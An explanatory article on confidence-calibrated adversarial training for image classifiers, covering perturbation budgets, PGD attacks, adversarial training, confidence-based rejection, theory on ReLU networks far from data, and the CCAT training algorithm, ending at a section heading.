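# Confidence-calibrated adversarial training: teaching a classifier to lose confidence on perturbed inputs and reject them

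## Adversarial perturbations, confidence and the option to reject

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) trains an image classifier to be less confident on tampered images, so that a confidence threshold can reject them. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) proposed it in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* because adversarial training, the standard defence, usually leaves a network vulnerable to kinds of tampering it wasn't trained on. They trained on one kind and reported protection against several others. Other researchers have since tested CCAT with stronger attacks than the original paper used, and its measured performance depends considerably on how one counts rejected images.

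### Adversarial examples and budgets

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image, $x$, and returns one of $K$ labels. Suppose it gives $x$ the correct label $y$. An adversarial example is an image $\tilde{x} = x + \delta$ that the classifier gives a label other than $y$, where $\delta$ is a small change. People often cannot see the difference between the two images.

Most experiments on CCAT use three collections of small images, each with ten classes:

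- MNIST: handwritten digits in greyscale, 28 by 28 pixels, the easiest of the three.
- SVHN: digits again, cropped from colour photographs of house numbers, 32 by 32 pixels.
- CIFAR-10: colour photographs of animals and vehicles, also 32 by 32, and the usual yardstick for defences.

"Small" needs a number. Researchers pick a norm, which is a way of measuring the size of $\delta$, and a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the largest size an attacker may use. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), Stutz and colleagues used four norms with these budgets:

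| Norm | What it measures | MNIST | SVHN and CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ | the largest change to any single value | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| $L_2$ | the ordinary straight-line length of the change | 3 | 2 |
| $L_1$ | the sum of all the changes, ignoring sign | 18 | 24 |
| $L_0$ | how many places change at all, by however much | 15 | 10 |

An $L_\infty$ budget of 0.03 allows a value of 0.50 to change to any value between 0.47 and 0.53. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, 0.03 is a little under 8 steps (many papers use exactly 8/255, about 0.031). Every value in the image may change at once, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, one for each colour channel of each pixel.

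On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the $L_2$ budget of 2 allows every change that the $L_\infty$ budget of 0.03 allows, as well as others. Shifting all 3,072 values by 0.03 gives a change with $L_2$ length $0.03 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.66$, which is within the $L_2$ budget. If the measured error rate is clearly lower under the $L_2$ budget than under the $L_\infty$ budget, the $L_2$ attack was probably too weak. Neither the $L_1$ budget of 24 nor the $L_\infty$ budget contains the other. The same shift has an $L_1$ length of about 92, which is far over 24, but the $L_1$ budget allows 24 values to change from fully dark to fully bright, which the $L_\infty$ budget forbids.

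A perturbation budget only approximates the requirement that a person would still give the image the same label. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out that an attacker who can change every value by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, which no classifier can withstand.

The threat model consists of the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker can compute the network's gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. Attacks within the norm and budget used in training are "seen", and all others are "unseen". For CCAT, only $L_\infty$ attacks within the budgets in the table are seen.

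### Confidence and loss

The last layer of a network produces one raw score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$f_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and frog, and a photograph of a cat gets the scores 4, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into the probabilities 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The prediction is "cat", and the confidence, meaning the largest probability, is 0.936. If an attacker perturbs the photograph so that the scores become 1, 3 and 0, softmax gives 0.114, 0.844 and 0.042, and the prediction becomes "dog" with a confidence of 0.844. A network's confidence need not match how often it is right. With $K$ classes, the lowest possible confidence is $1/K$ (a third here, 0.1 with ten classes), which occurs when the output is uniform, with the same probability on every class.

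Training lowers a loss, usually the cross-entropy. For a single correct label it is $-\ln f_y(x)$, the negative logarithm of the probability on that label. In the example it is 0.07 for the clean photograph and 2.17 for the perturbed one. The general form compares the output with a target distribution $t$ over the classes,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k t_k \ln f_k(x),$$

and is lowest when the output equals the target. Ordinary training puts the whole target on the correct label (a "one-hot" target). CCAT spreads it out towards uniform as the perturbation grows.

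### Finding the perturbation: projected gradient descent

A white-box attacker can run training in reverse, holding the weights fixed and changing the pixels so that the loss goes up. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which keeps that name even though it climbs:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value, which shows whether raising that value raises or lowers the loss.
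3. Move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: pull any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to the limit, and any value outside the range 0 to 1 back into it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

As a formula, with $\Pi$ for the projection, one round is

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x^{(t)}), y)\right).$$

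Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, use a perturbation budget of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and ten iterations, which are now common settings for training on CIFAR-10. Four steps in one direction move a pixel value from its original level to the limit, so ten iterations leave room to change direction.

An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size $\epsilon$. It needs little computation but is a poor attack to train against. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against it with large $\epsilon$, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations it produces and had no resistance to PGD.

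PGD finds only a local maximum of the loss, and a higher one could exist elsewhere. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues took five images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each one. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. The evidence is good, but it comes from networks trained with one-hot targets and an attacker who maximises cross-entropy. If a network is trained towards other targets, its local maxima could vary much more in height, and a few runs of PGD would then be a poor guide to what an attacker with more time can find.

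### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues wrote the defence as a min-max problem. Write $M_w(x, y)$ for the highest loss that any change within the budget can cause on the image $x$ when the network has the weights $w$:

$$M_w(x, y) = \max_{\tilde{x}} \, \mathcal{L}(f(\tilde{x}), y) \quad \text{over all } \tilde{x} \text{ with } \|\tilde{x} - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Adversarial training looks for the weights that make this worst loss as small as possible on average:

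$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\left[M_w(x, y)\right]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the worst perturbation within the budget, and the defender solves the outer minimisation by choosing weights that keep the loss low under that perturbation. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each image in a batch against the current weights, then makes an ordinary update on the perturbed images with their original labels. Danskin's theorem justifies taking the gradient at the worst perturbation. Its conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the training loss still falls steadily.

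Their wide network for CIFAR-10 had 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. After adversarial training with a budget of 8 brightness steps, its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The 45.8% is a robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly when an attacker may perturb every one of them. They called the result "still far from satisfactory".

There are two common ways to mix the batches. The formula above describes training on adversarial examples only, or AT-100%. The alternative, AT-50%, perturbs half of each batch and leaves the other half clean, which amounts to adding the ordinary loss to the adversarial one:

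$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\left[M_w(x, y) + \mathcal{L}(f(x), y)\right]$$

The clean half of each batch improves accuracy on clean images but usually reduces robustness. In Stutz and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the error on clean images was 8.3% with normal training, 16.6% with AT-50% and 19.4% with AT-100%. When both adversarially trained networks could reject inputs, AT-50% had the higher error under seen attacks, at 62.7% against 59.9% for AT-100%. The gap was wider on SVHN, at 56.0% against 48.3%. AT-50% is the fairer baseline for CCAT because CCAT also uses half-clean batches.

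### Letting the classifier decline

Adversarial training requires the correct label for every perturbed image. A classifier with a reject option can also output $\bot$, meaning "no answer". The simplest rule returns the most probable label if its confidence is at least a threshold $\tau$, and $\bot$ otherwise. With $\tau = 0.9$, the classifier in the example above accepts the clean cat image (confidence 0.936) and rejects the incorrect dog prediction (0.844), but with $\tau = 0.8$ it accepts both.

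Such a classifier can accept a wrong answer or reject an input that it would have labelled correctly. Raising the threshold $\tau$ reduces the first kind of mistake but increases the second. Stutz and colleagues chose $\tau$ so that the classifier rejects at most 1% of the clean images it classifies correctly.

Rejecting an input can cause serious problems. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign. The car may not know how to react, and a human has to step in. An attacker who cannot make the classifier accept and misclassify an input may be satisfied with causing a rejection. Some error measures count a rejected perturbation as an error and others don't, and the choice of measure can change a method's score a great deal.

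The reject option also changes what the attacker should aim for. Standard PGD lowers the probability of the correct label, regardless of how the remaining probability is spread over the wrong labels. Compare two perturbed images of cats, one with the output 0.10, 0.46, 0.44 and the other with 0.15, 0.84, 0.01, where the first number is the probability of "cat". Standard PGD would select the first because its loss is higher (2.30 against 1.90), but its confidence is only 0.46, so a threshold of 0.8 rejects it. The second is accepted. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence, including its rejection rule, and against a confidence threshold it should maximise the probability of a wrong label directly. Stutz and colleagues note that several earlier detectors of adversarial examples proved ineffective once the attacker took the detector into account.

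### What classifiers reach without rejecting

A classifier that can reject inputs is only worth using if it beats one that always answers. The best public record of classifiers that always answer is RobustBench, a leaderboard that tests defended classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. On CIFAR-10 with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, a network with standard training classifies 94.78% of images correctly when they are clean and 0.0% under attack. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues now gets 44.04% right under attack.

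The top entry has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, so an attacker can still get a wrong label for about one image in four. It is a very large network that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained with an extra 300 million synthetic images in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024).

Some recent papers give a higher figure. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists MeanSparse as the most robust method, at 75.28% under plain AutoAttack. RobustBench also records an attack that works around the component MeanSparse adds to the network, which lowers the score to 73.10%, below the top entry. Other entries fell further under attacks chosen for them, one from 71.28% to 64.20% and another from 18.50% to 7.40%. A standard set of attacks can therefore overestimate the robustness of an unusual defence such as CCAT.

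The record has changed little recently. In July 2026, Bunzel counted 98 robust models for this setting, none published after 2024, with a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) still treat the architecture of the top entry as the state of the art. Their own method, which adds random noise to each input at test time, ranks second under AutoAttack by their own account. Huang and colleagues explain that RobustBench excludes defences that rely on such randomness because adaptive attacks frequently break them.

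Requiring a robust classifier to always answer also lowers its accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared the robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture and found that the robust models were 7.59 percentage points less accurate on average. The gap is smaller for the best models.

These figures are not directly comparable with CCAT's results from 2020, because Stutz and colleagues used a small network of 4.3 million weights, a slightly smaller budget, and a different way of counting errors. A more useful comparison is with the accuracy that classifiers of this kind seem likely to reach. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to adversarial training and predicted that robust accuracy in this setting will rise slowly and then level off near 90%, with large gains over their own model already impractical to achieve by adding computing power.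 From a small study with human volunteers, they estimated that people also level off near 90%, because some perturbations within the budget produce images that no longer fit their original label. Declining to answer is arguably the correct response to such an image, and a classifier without a reject option cannot do that.

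## The argument that low confidence extends further than high confidence

Stutz and colleagues base their case for CCAT on how a network behaves on inputs unlike its training data. Call the set of all images within the perturbation budget of a training image the training ball around that image. The argument then has five premises:

1. Adversarial training rewards high confidence in the correct label throughout the training ball, and its loss doesn't cover anything outside.
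2. A network cannot sensibly continue a high-confidence prediction for one class into arbitrary regions, or across the space between two classes.
3. It can continue a uniform prediction into those regions.
4. A network trained to be uniform at the edge of the ball will therefore stay close to uniform beyond it.
5. A confidence threshold will therefore reject unseen attacks.

Premises 1 to 3 are mostly right. Premise 4 is an unproven empirical hypothesis, and premise 5 depends on it holding even at the points an attacker would choose.

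### Confidence inside the training ball

Adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst point in each ball, which limits the loss everywhere else in the ball. If the worst loss is 0.1, the correct label has a probability of at least $e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$ at every point in the ball. Neither this loss nor CCAT's has a term for points outside the ball, so the network's behaviour there depends on chance and on what it learned inside the ball.

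Adversarially trained networks are often much less confident than their training target. On CIFAR-10 they get many of the worst points wrong, and cross-entropy is high for confident mistakes (a probability of 0.01 on the correct label gives a loss of 4.6), so lower confidence reduces the average loss. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 robust models from RobustBench with normally trained networks of the same architectures. The robust models were less confident in their wrong predictions, even on clean images.

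Grabinski and colleagues also used AUC to measure how well confidence separates correct predictions on clean images from wrong predictions on attacked ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, the robust models averaged 0.92 and the normal ones 0.52. Under the Square attack, a black-box random search, the averages were 0.92 and 0.84, so the gap shrank from 0.40 to 0.08. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that robust models overfit to the gradient attacks used in training. This fits the diagnosis behind CCAT, but the Square attack differs from PGD in how it searches, and the result is little evidence about larger distances.

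### Between a "2" and a "7"

Stutz and colleagues illustrate premises 2 and 3 with two MNIST test images, a "2" ($x$) and a "7" ($x'$). They blend one into the other,

$$(1-\kappa)\,x + \kappa\,x', \qquad 0 \le \kappa \le 1,$$

and plot the probability of every class as $\kappa$ rises. The adversarially trained network gives high-confidence predictions along almost the whole path, including for blends that look like neither digit. CCAT's output quickly drops to nearly uniform and becomes confident again only close to the "7".

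Softmax probabilities change continuously, so if a network is 99% sure of "2" at one end of a path between two images and 99% sure of "7" at the other, the two probabilities must be equal somewhere along the path, and neither can exceed 0.5 there. A network that is confident almost everywhere must make this change within a narrow band, whose position is more or less arbitrary. Uniform predictions around the "2" and the "7" avoid this problem because they are the same where the two regions meet.

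The plot includes points outside the training budget. A "2" and a "7" almost certainly have some pixel that is black in one and white in the other, so the $L_\infty$ distance from the "2" is about $\kappa$. With a budget of 0.3, the path leaves the ball around the "2" at $\kappa = 0.3$ and enters the ball around the "7" at $\kappa = 0.7$. Between the two balls, the network's predictions stay near uniform. But this path is only one line through a 784-dimensional space, and an attacker would instead look for the direction in which confidence in a wrong label is highest.

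A test of adversarial directions in the same paper gives better, more relevant evidence than the blended digits. Stutz and colleagues ran PGD-Conf, their attack that maximises the confidence of a wrong class, on the first ten SVHN test images and the first five from CIFAR-10, then extended each perturbation past the budget. The adversarially trained networks usually switched to another label with high confidence, often just past the budget. CCAT's predictions usually became nearly uniform early and stayed that way, with a few exceptions they acknowledge. However, the test covers only fifteen images, and the attack optimised each direction for success within the budget.

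Premise 2 also has limits. A photograph of a cat perturbed by twice the budget usually still looks like a cat, and an ideal classifier would be confident about it. The premise holds in regions where no class is correct, such as uniformly grey images. Between the budget and those regions, CCAT gives up some correct answers in exchange for a safer default of low confidence.

A bigger problem with premise 3 is that new clean images also lie outside the training balls. A new photograph of a cat practically never matches a training photograph to within 0.03 at all 3,072 values. A network that predicted uniform probabilities everywhere outside the balls would therefore reject almost every test image. But CCAT classifies about 90% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and the threshold is set to accept 99% of those. So it must extend high confidence beyond the balls in the directions in which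 natural images vary, and low confidence in the directions attackers use. Whether it rejects an unseen attack depends on how it has learned to distinguish the two.

### Why staying uniform is a hypothesis

Stutz and colleagues word this argument cautiously. They "hypothesize" that high-confidence targets cause adversarial training's poor generalization, and they report that "in practice" low confidence extends beyond the ball of perturbations used in training.

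Low confidence may extend beyond the training ball because of how most image classifiers are built. They use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise affine, meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. If all the scores are equal and flat at the edge of the training ball, they stay equal until the input crosses into another region. CCAT encourages this flatness by making the target fall steeply near the clean image. With its usual settings, the extra weight on the correct label is only about 0.1% halfway to the edge.

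The network can still change its behaviour in the next region, and the training loss cannot prevent that. Take a classifier with two classes, and let $r$ be the distance from a training image divided by the budget, so that $r = 1$ is the edge of the ball. Suppose the correct label's score exceeds the wrong label's score by

$$d(r) = 5\max(0,\, 1-2r) \;-\; 20\max(0,\, r-1.2).$$

At the clean image, $d = 5$ and the classifier is 99.3% confident in the correct label. Between $r = 0.5$ and the edge at $r = 1$, $d = 0$ and the output is uniform, which is roughly what CCAT trains for. At $r = 1.4$, $d = -4$ and the classifier is 98.2% confident in the wrong label. Deleting the second term would remove this confident error without changing the training loss, since the term is zero for every $r$ up to 1.

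A proof of premise 4 therefore can't rely on the training loss alone. It would also need a fact about which functions gradient descent tends to find. A ReLU unit that is inactive on every training input receives no gradient, so training doesn't correct it. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would at least shrink the unit's weights, but Stutz and colleagues trained without it.

### ReLU networks far from the data

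The best-known theorem about the confidence of ReLU networks far from their training data points the other way. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, considered what happens when one multiplies an input $x$ by a growing factor $s$. On each region, write the score of class $k$ as $\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ holds the slopes and $a_k$ is a constant. Suppose that no two classes have identical slopes in any region. Then for almost every $x$ there is a class $k$ with

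$$\lim_{s \to \infty} \frac{e^{z_k(sx)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(sx)}} = 1,$$

where $z_k$ is the raw score. In other words, the network becomes arbitrarily confident about some class if one goes far enough in almost any direction.

The proof has three steps:

1. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never re-enter it. There are finitely many regions, so the ray $sx$ must eventually stay in a single region for good.
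2. Inside that last region, the score of class $k$ is $s\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$. For almost every $x$, one class $k^*$ has a strictly larger slope along the ray than all the others, so its lead over each of them grows in proportion to $s$.
3. The probability of $k^*$ is 1 divided by 1 plus a sum of terms $e^{-\text{lead}}$. Each of these terms shrinks to zero, so the probability approaches 1.

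Even tiny differences in slope eventually produce high confidence. Suppose three classes have the scores $0.02s$, $0.01s$ and 0. At $s = 1$ the highest probability is 0.337, close to the uniform value of 1/3. At $s = 100$ it is 0.665, and at $s = 1000$ it is above 0.9999.

The theorem covers convolutional and residual networks, including the kind used for CCAT, however they are trained, as long as the condition on the slopes is met. A network would avoid the theorem only if it had classes with exactly identical slopes in its outermost regions, and Hein and colleagues say how to enforce that through training is an open question. They add that neither rescaling the scores nor adding a reject option solves the problem.

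Other architectures can have the property that CCAT needs. A radial basis function network computes each score as a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training points $x_l$:

$$z_k(x) = \sum_l w_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|_2^2}.$$

Far from all training points, every bump fades to zero, so all the scores approach zero and each class's softmax probability approaches $1/K$. Hein and colleagues prove this and give an explicit distance beyond which every probability is within a chosen tolerance of $1/K$. A version of premise 4 is therefore a theorem for such a network, but nobody had a similar result for the networks that classify images well.

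### Why images escape the limit

The theorem doesn't refute premise 4 either, because images cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Multiplying an image by $s$ produces a valid image only until its brightest value reaches 1, so an image that already contains a 1 cannot be scaled up. All possible CIFAR-10 images lie in a box whose longest diagonal is $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$, and the region in which the proof takes its limit may be entirely outside it. Inside the box, a ReLU network's predictions could still be close to uniform wherever they should be.

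Ordinary networks can be highly confident on noise even inside the box. Hein and colleagues took random noise images and scaled each one up until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor for a normally trained CIFAR-10 network was 8.1. They then clipped the scaled images back into the box by setting every value above 1 to 1. On each of the four datasets they used, more than 98% of the clipped images got a confidence above 95%. The theorem's construction therefore works in practice inside the box for ordinary networks, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

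### Lowering confidence around noise

Hein and colleagues proposed a training method for this purpose, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET). Half of each batch consists of ordinary training images with their labels. The other half consists of noise images, made by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing values at random, then blurring the result and stretching its contrast. For each noise image $Z$, PGD searches within an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.3 for the point where the network is most confident about any class, and training lowers the confidence there. The loss is

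$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\ln f_y(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|u - Z\|_\infty \le 0.3} \; \max_k \, \ln f_k(u)\right].$$

The second term is smallest when the output is uniform throughout the ball around the noise image. A simpler variant, CEDA, lowers the confidence at the noise images without searching the ball around each one.

These were the average confidences of networks trained on CIFAR-10:

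| Input | Normal training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| Photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise perturbed to raise confidence, budget 0.3 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| Adversarial examples, budget 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

CEDA gives a reason to doubt premise 4. The network learned to give perfectly uniform predictions on noise, including noise it had not seen in training, yet an attacker could find a point near a noise image where it was almost fully confident. Low confidence extended to new random points but not to points found by an adversarial search. CCAT, like ACET, searches for worst-case points during training, but only inside its balls. Just outside them it is in a similar position to CEDA, because training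 has not searched there.

ACET also gives some support to the premise. It never trained on adversarial examples made from real images, yet its confidence on them fell to 0.633, which Hein and colleagues call somewhat unexpected. That is far above uniform confidence, and the AUC for telling these examples from clean images was only 0.51, about as good as guessing. ACET had no effect on photographs of other objects. Low confidence seems to have spread to images that share some structure with the training noise, and much less to images that resemble real photographs.

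Results inside the box also varied a lot between datasets in the scaling test. After ACET, which trains a network specifically for low confidence on noise, the share of scaled and clipped noise images with a confidence above 95% was 0% on MNIST, 3.4% on CIFAR-10 and 50.2% on SVHN. The median scaling factor on SVHN was about 50, at which clipping sets about 98% of the values to full brightness and leaves an image nearly white.

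CCAT starts from real training images and lowers confidence close to them, so it protects against anything else only if the low confidence extends further from the data. ACET starts from noise and lowers confidence only far from the data. Any protection it gives against ordinary adversarial examples therefore depends on low confidence extending to the area around real images.

### Distal adversarial examples

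A distal adversarial example is a noise image optimised to make the classifier confident. It belongs to no class, so accepting it is always a mistake. Stutz and colleagues used these images to test how far CCAT's low confidence extends. They started from uniform random noise and ran PGD within an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on SVHN and CIFAR-10. A random noise image is typically at an $L_2$ distance of at least 16 from any CIFAR-10 photograph, eight times the $L_2$ budget, so these inputs are far outside the training balls.

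CCAT accepted none of the noise images on all three datasets, while networks trained with half-clean adversarial training (AT-50%) accepted 100% on MNIST, 86.3% on SVHN and 75.0% on CIFAR-10. This is the clearest case of low confidence extending beyond the training data, because CCAT was not trained on noise images. However, the test on SVHN and CIFAR-10 was fairly gentle, as it used a tenth of the perturbation budget that Hein and colleagues allowed around their noise images.

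The result may also depend less on distance than it seems to. Stutz and colleagues report that CCAT rejected every test image corrupted with Gaussian noise or shot noise, and they suggest this is because such noise resembles the $L_\infty$ perturbations used in training. If CCAT has learned to lower its confidence on fine-grained patterns, it will reject random noise at any distance from the original image, and it could still accept a perturbation with a smoother pattern.

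On CIFAR-10, CCAT rejected every distal example, but its error under $L_\infty$ attacks with twice the training budget was 92.4%. Some of that failure starts inside the training ball, where the model often didn't learn the uniform predictions that training aimed for. Low confidence on noise far from the data is therefore a poor guide to confidence just outside the ball, where most unseen attacks operate.

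### From low confidence to rejection

Premise 5 is easier to satisfy than premise 4 in one respect, because the classifier doesn't have to predict a uniform distribution. Its confidence only has to be below the threshold, which was about 0.6 for CCAT on SVHN. But its confidence in wrong labels must stay below the threshold at every point the attacker can reach. Even if confidence is low at 99.9% of the points around an image, an attacker who can find one of the others still succeeds.

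Confident wrong answers near an input are hard to find, partly because of CCAT's design. PGD follows the gradient of the confidence, which is close to zero where the confidence is flat. Stutz and colleagues found that CCAT made the attacker's search harder, and they needed up to 1,000 iterations against it, while 200 were enough against adversarial training. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports a related problem, in which some overconfident models lost much of their apparent robustness after a simple rescaling of their scores. The same correction was less effective on underconfident models. A failed attack on CCAT can mean that no confident wrong answer exists nearby or that the search stalled in a flat region before reaching one, and stronger attacks are the only way to tell which.

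## The training target and the algorithm

CCAT differs from adversarial training with half-clean batches in two ways. The attack maximizes confidence in a wrong class instead of the loss, and the target for the perturbed image is a mixture of the correct label and the uniform distribution. The rest of the procedure, including the cross-entropy loss, is the same.

### One update, step by step

Stutz and colleagues present the method as a short algorithm. To update the weights once, the trainer does the following:

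1. Draw a random batch of $B$ labelled images and split it in half.
2. For each image $x$ in the first half, with correct label $y$, search within the budget for the perturbation $\delta$ that makes the network most confident in any wrong class:
$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \max_{k \ne y} \; f_k(x + \delta)$$
3. Measure the size of this perturbation as a fraction of the budget, $r = \|\delta\|_\infty / \epsilon$.
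4. Compute the weight that stays on the correct label, $\lambda = (1 - \min(1, r))^\rho$.
5. Build the target $t$, which mixes the one-hot label with the uniform distribution:
$$t_k = \lambda \cdot \mathrm{onehot}_k(y) + (1 - \lambda)\,\frac{1}{K}$$
6. Add the cross-entropy of the perturbed images against their mixed targets to the cross-entropy of the clean images against their ordinary labels, and update the weights to lower the sum:
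$$\sum_{b \,\in\, \text{first half}} \mathcal{L}(f(x_b + \delta_b), t_b) \; + \sum_{b \,\in\, \text{second half}} \mathcal{L}(f(x_b), y_b)$$

The function in step 4 is the transition function, and its power $\rho$ sets how fast the weight on the correct label falls. The minimum in that formula has no effect during training, because the attack never exceeds the budget. It only shows that the intended output beyond the budget is uniform.

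Batches are random, so the same photograph appears clean in some epochs and perturbed in others.

### How fast the target fades

In the mixed target, the correct class gets $\lambda + (1-\lambda)/K$ and every wrong class gets $(1-\lambda)/K$, so the correct class leads each of the others by exactly $\lambda$. Take ten classes, $\rho = 10$ and a perturbation that uses 10% of the budget. Then $\lambda = 0.9^{10} = 0.349$. The remaining 0.651 spreads evenly over all ten classes, including the correct one, which ends up with $0.349 + 0.065 = 0.414$. The table compares this setting with $\rho = 1$, where the weight falls in a straight line:

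| Share of the budget used | $\lambda$ ($\rho = 10$) | Correct class ($\rho = 10$) | Each wrong class ($\rho = 10$) | Correct class ($\rho = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.599 | 0.639 | 0.040 | 0.955 |
| 10% | 0.349 | 0.414 | 0.065 | 0.91 |
| 25% | 0.056 | 0.151 | 0.094 | 0.775 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.100 | 0.55 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With $\rho = 10$, the target drops steeply from one-hot towards uniform as the perturbation grows. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, a single brightness step, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store, uses 13% of the perturbation budget and lowers the correct class's target to 0.32.

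The target is the same whether the attack shifts one value by 0.03 or all 3,072 of them.

A network that matched these targets around every test image would never accept a wrong answer, whatever the value of $\rho$. The correct class always has the highest target, except at the full budget, where all ten classes tie at 0.1 and the network rejects the image because 0.1 is below the threshold. A low $\rho$ would even be better for such a network, because it would keep giving correct answers under larger perturbations. The rejection threshold was about 0.3 for the networks trained with $\rho = 1$, and the target for the correct class stays above 0.3 until the perturbation uses 78% of the budget. With $\rho = 10$ on CIFAR-10, where the threshold was about 0.4, the target falls below the threshold at about 10% of the budget.

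The trained networks are far from this ideal, since at every value of $\rho$ attackers could make them accept wrong answers for a large share of images. Any reason to prefer a high $\rho$ must therefore come from what a network can learn in practice, or from how it behaves on perturbations beyond the budget.

### What an update does to the scores

The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the raw score of class $k$ is $f_k - t_k$. Gradient descent therefore raises the score of any class whose probability is below its target and lowers the score of any class above it. Suppose the attack has used the whole budget on a photograph of a cat, and the network now gives 0.6 to "dog" and 0.3 to "cat". The last two columns show the target minus the output, which is the direction and relative strength of the push on each score:

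| Class | Output | Push in adversarial training | Push in CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 0.3 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| Dog | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Each of the other eight | 0.0125 | −0.0125 | +0.0875 |

Both methods lower the score for "dog". Adversarial training raises the score for "cat", whereas CCAT lowers it, even though "cat" is the right answer, because 0.3 is above the target of 0.1. At the full budget, CCAT's loss doesn't depend on which label is correct. A network that is 99% confident and spreads the last 1% evenly has a loss of 6.1 whether its answer is right or wrong. The loss is lowest, at $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, when the output is uniform.

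CCAT is therefore barely robust to attack without its rejection threshold. When the networks were not allowed to reject inputs, PGD-Conf, the attack that maximises wrong-class confidence, caused CCAT to misclassify 91.0% of SVHN images and 95.0% of CIFAR-10 images. The figures for AT-50% were 56.9% and 61.3%. Anyone deploying a classifier without a rejection step would be much better off with ordinary adversarial training.

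### Why the attack maximises confidence

Training needs to find the same points as an adaptive attacker, namely those where a wrong class has high confidence.

Maximising the ordinary loss would often find different perturbations. A perturbed input that gets a probability of 0.001 for the correct class and 0.111 for each of the nine others has a very high loss, but training on it would correct almost nothing because the output is already close to uniform. With two classes, the two objectives pick the same perturbation, because lowering the probability of one class raises that of the other by the same amount.

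In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training and Detection*, a November 2019 preprint of the same work, Stutz, Hein and Schiele report that the attack's objective greatly affects the error of a trained CCAT network. On SVHN, the error was 2.6% when the attack maximised the loss and 38.5% when it maximised confidence.

The attack recomputes which wrong class is most probable at every step, so its target can switch from "dog" to "frog" halfway through. The alternative is to run a separate attack for each wrong class and keep the best result. With ten classes, this would take nine attacks per image and make training about nine times slower.

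Changing the attack's objective contributes little by itself. Stutz and colleagues also trained a network with the confidence-maximising attack but the ordinary one-hot target. With rejection allowed, its error was 52.5% on SVHN and 61.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 54.9% and 60.9% for standard AT-50%. CCAT reached 38.5% on SVHN, so most of its improvement there must come from the soft target, either alone or combined with the new objective. The comparison doesn't include a network trained with the soft target and the old loss-maximising attack, so it cannot separate those two possibilities.

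### Why half of each batch stays clean

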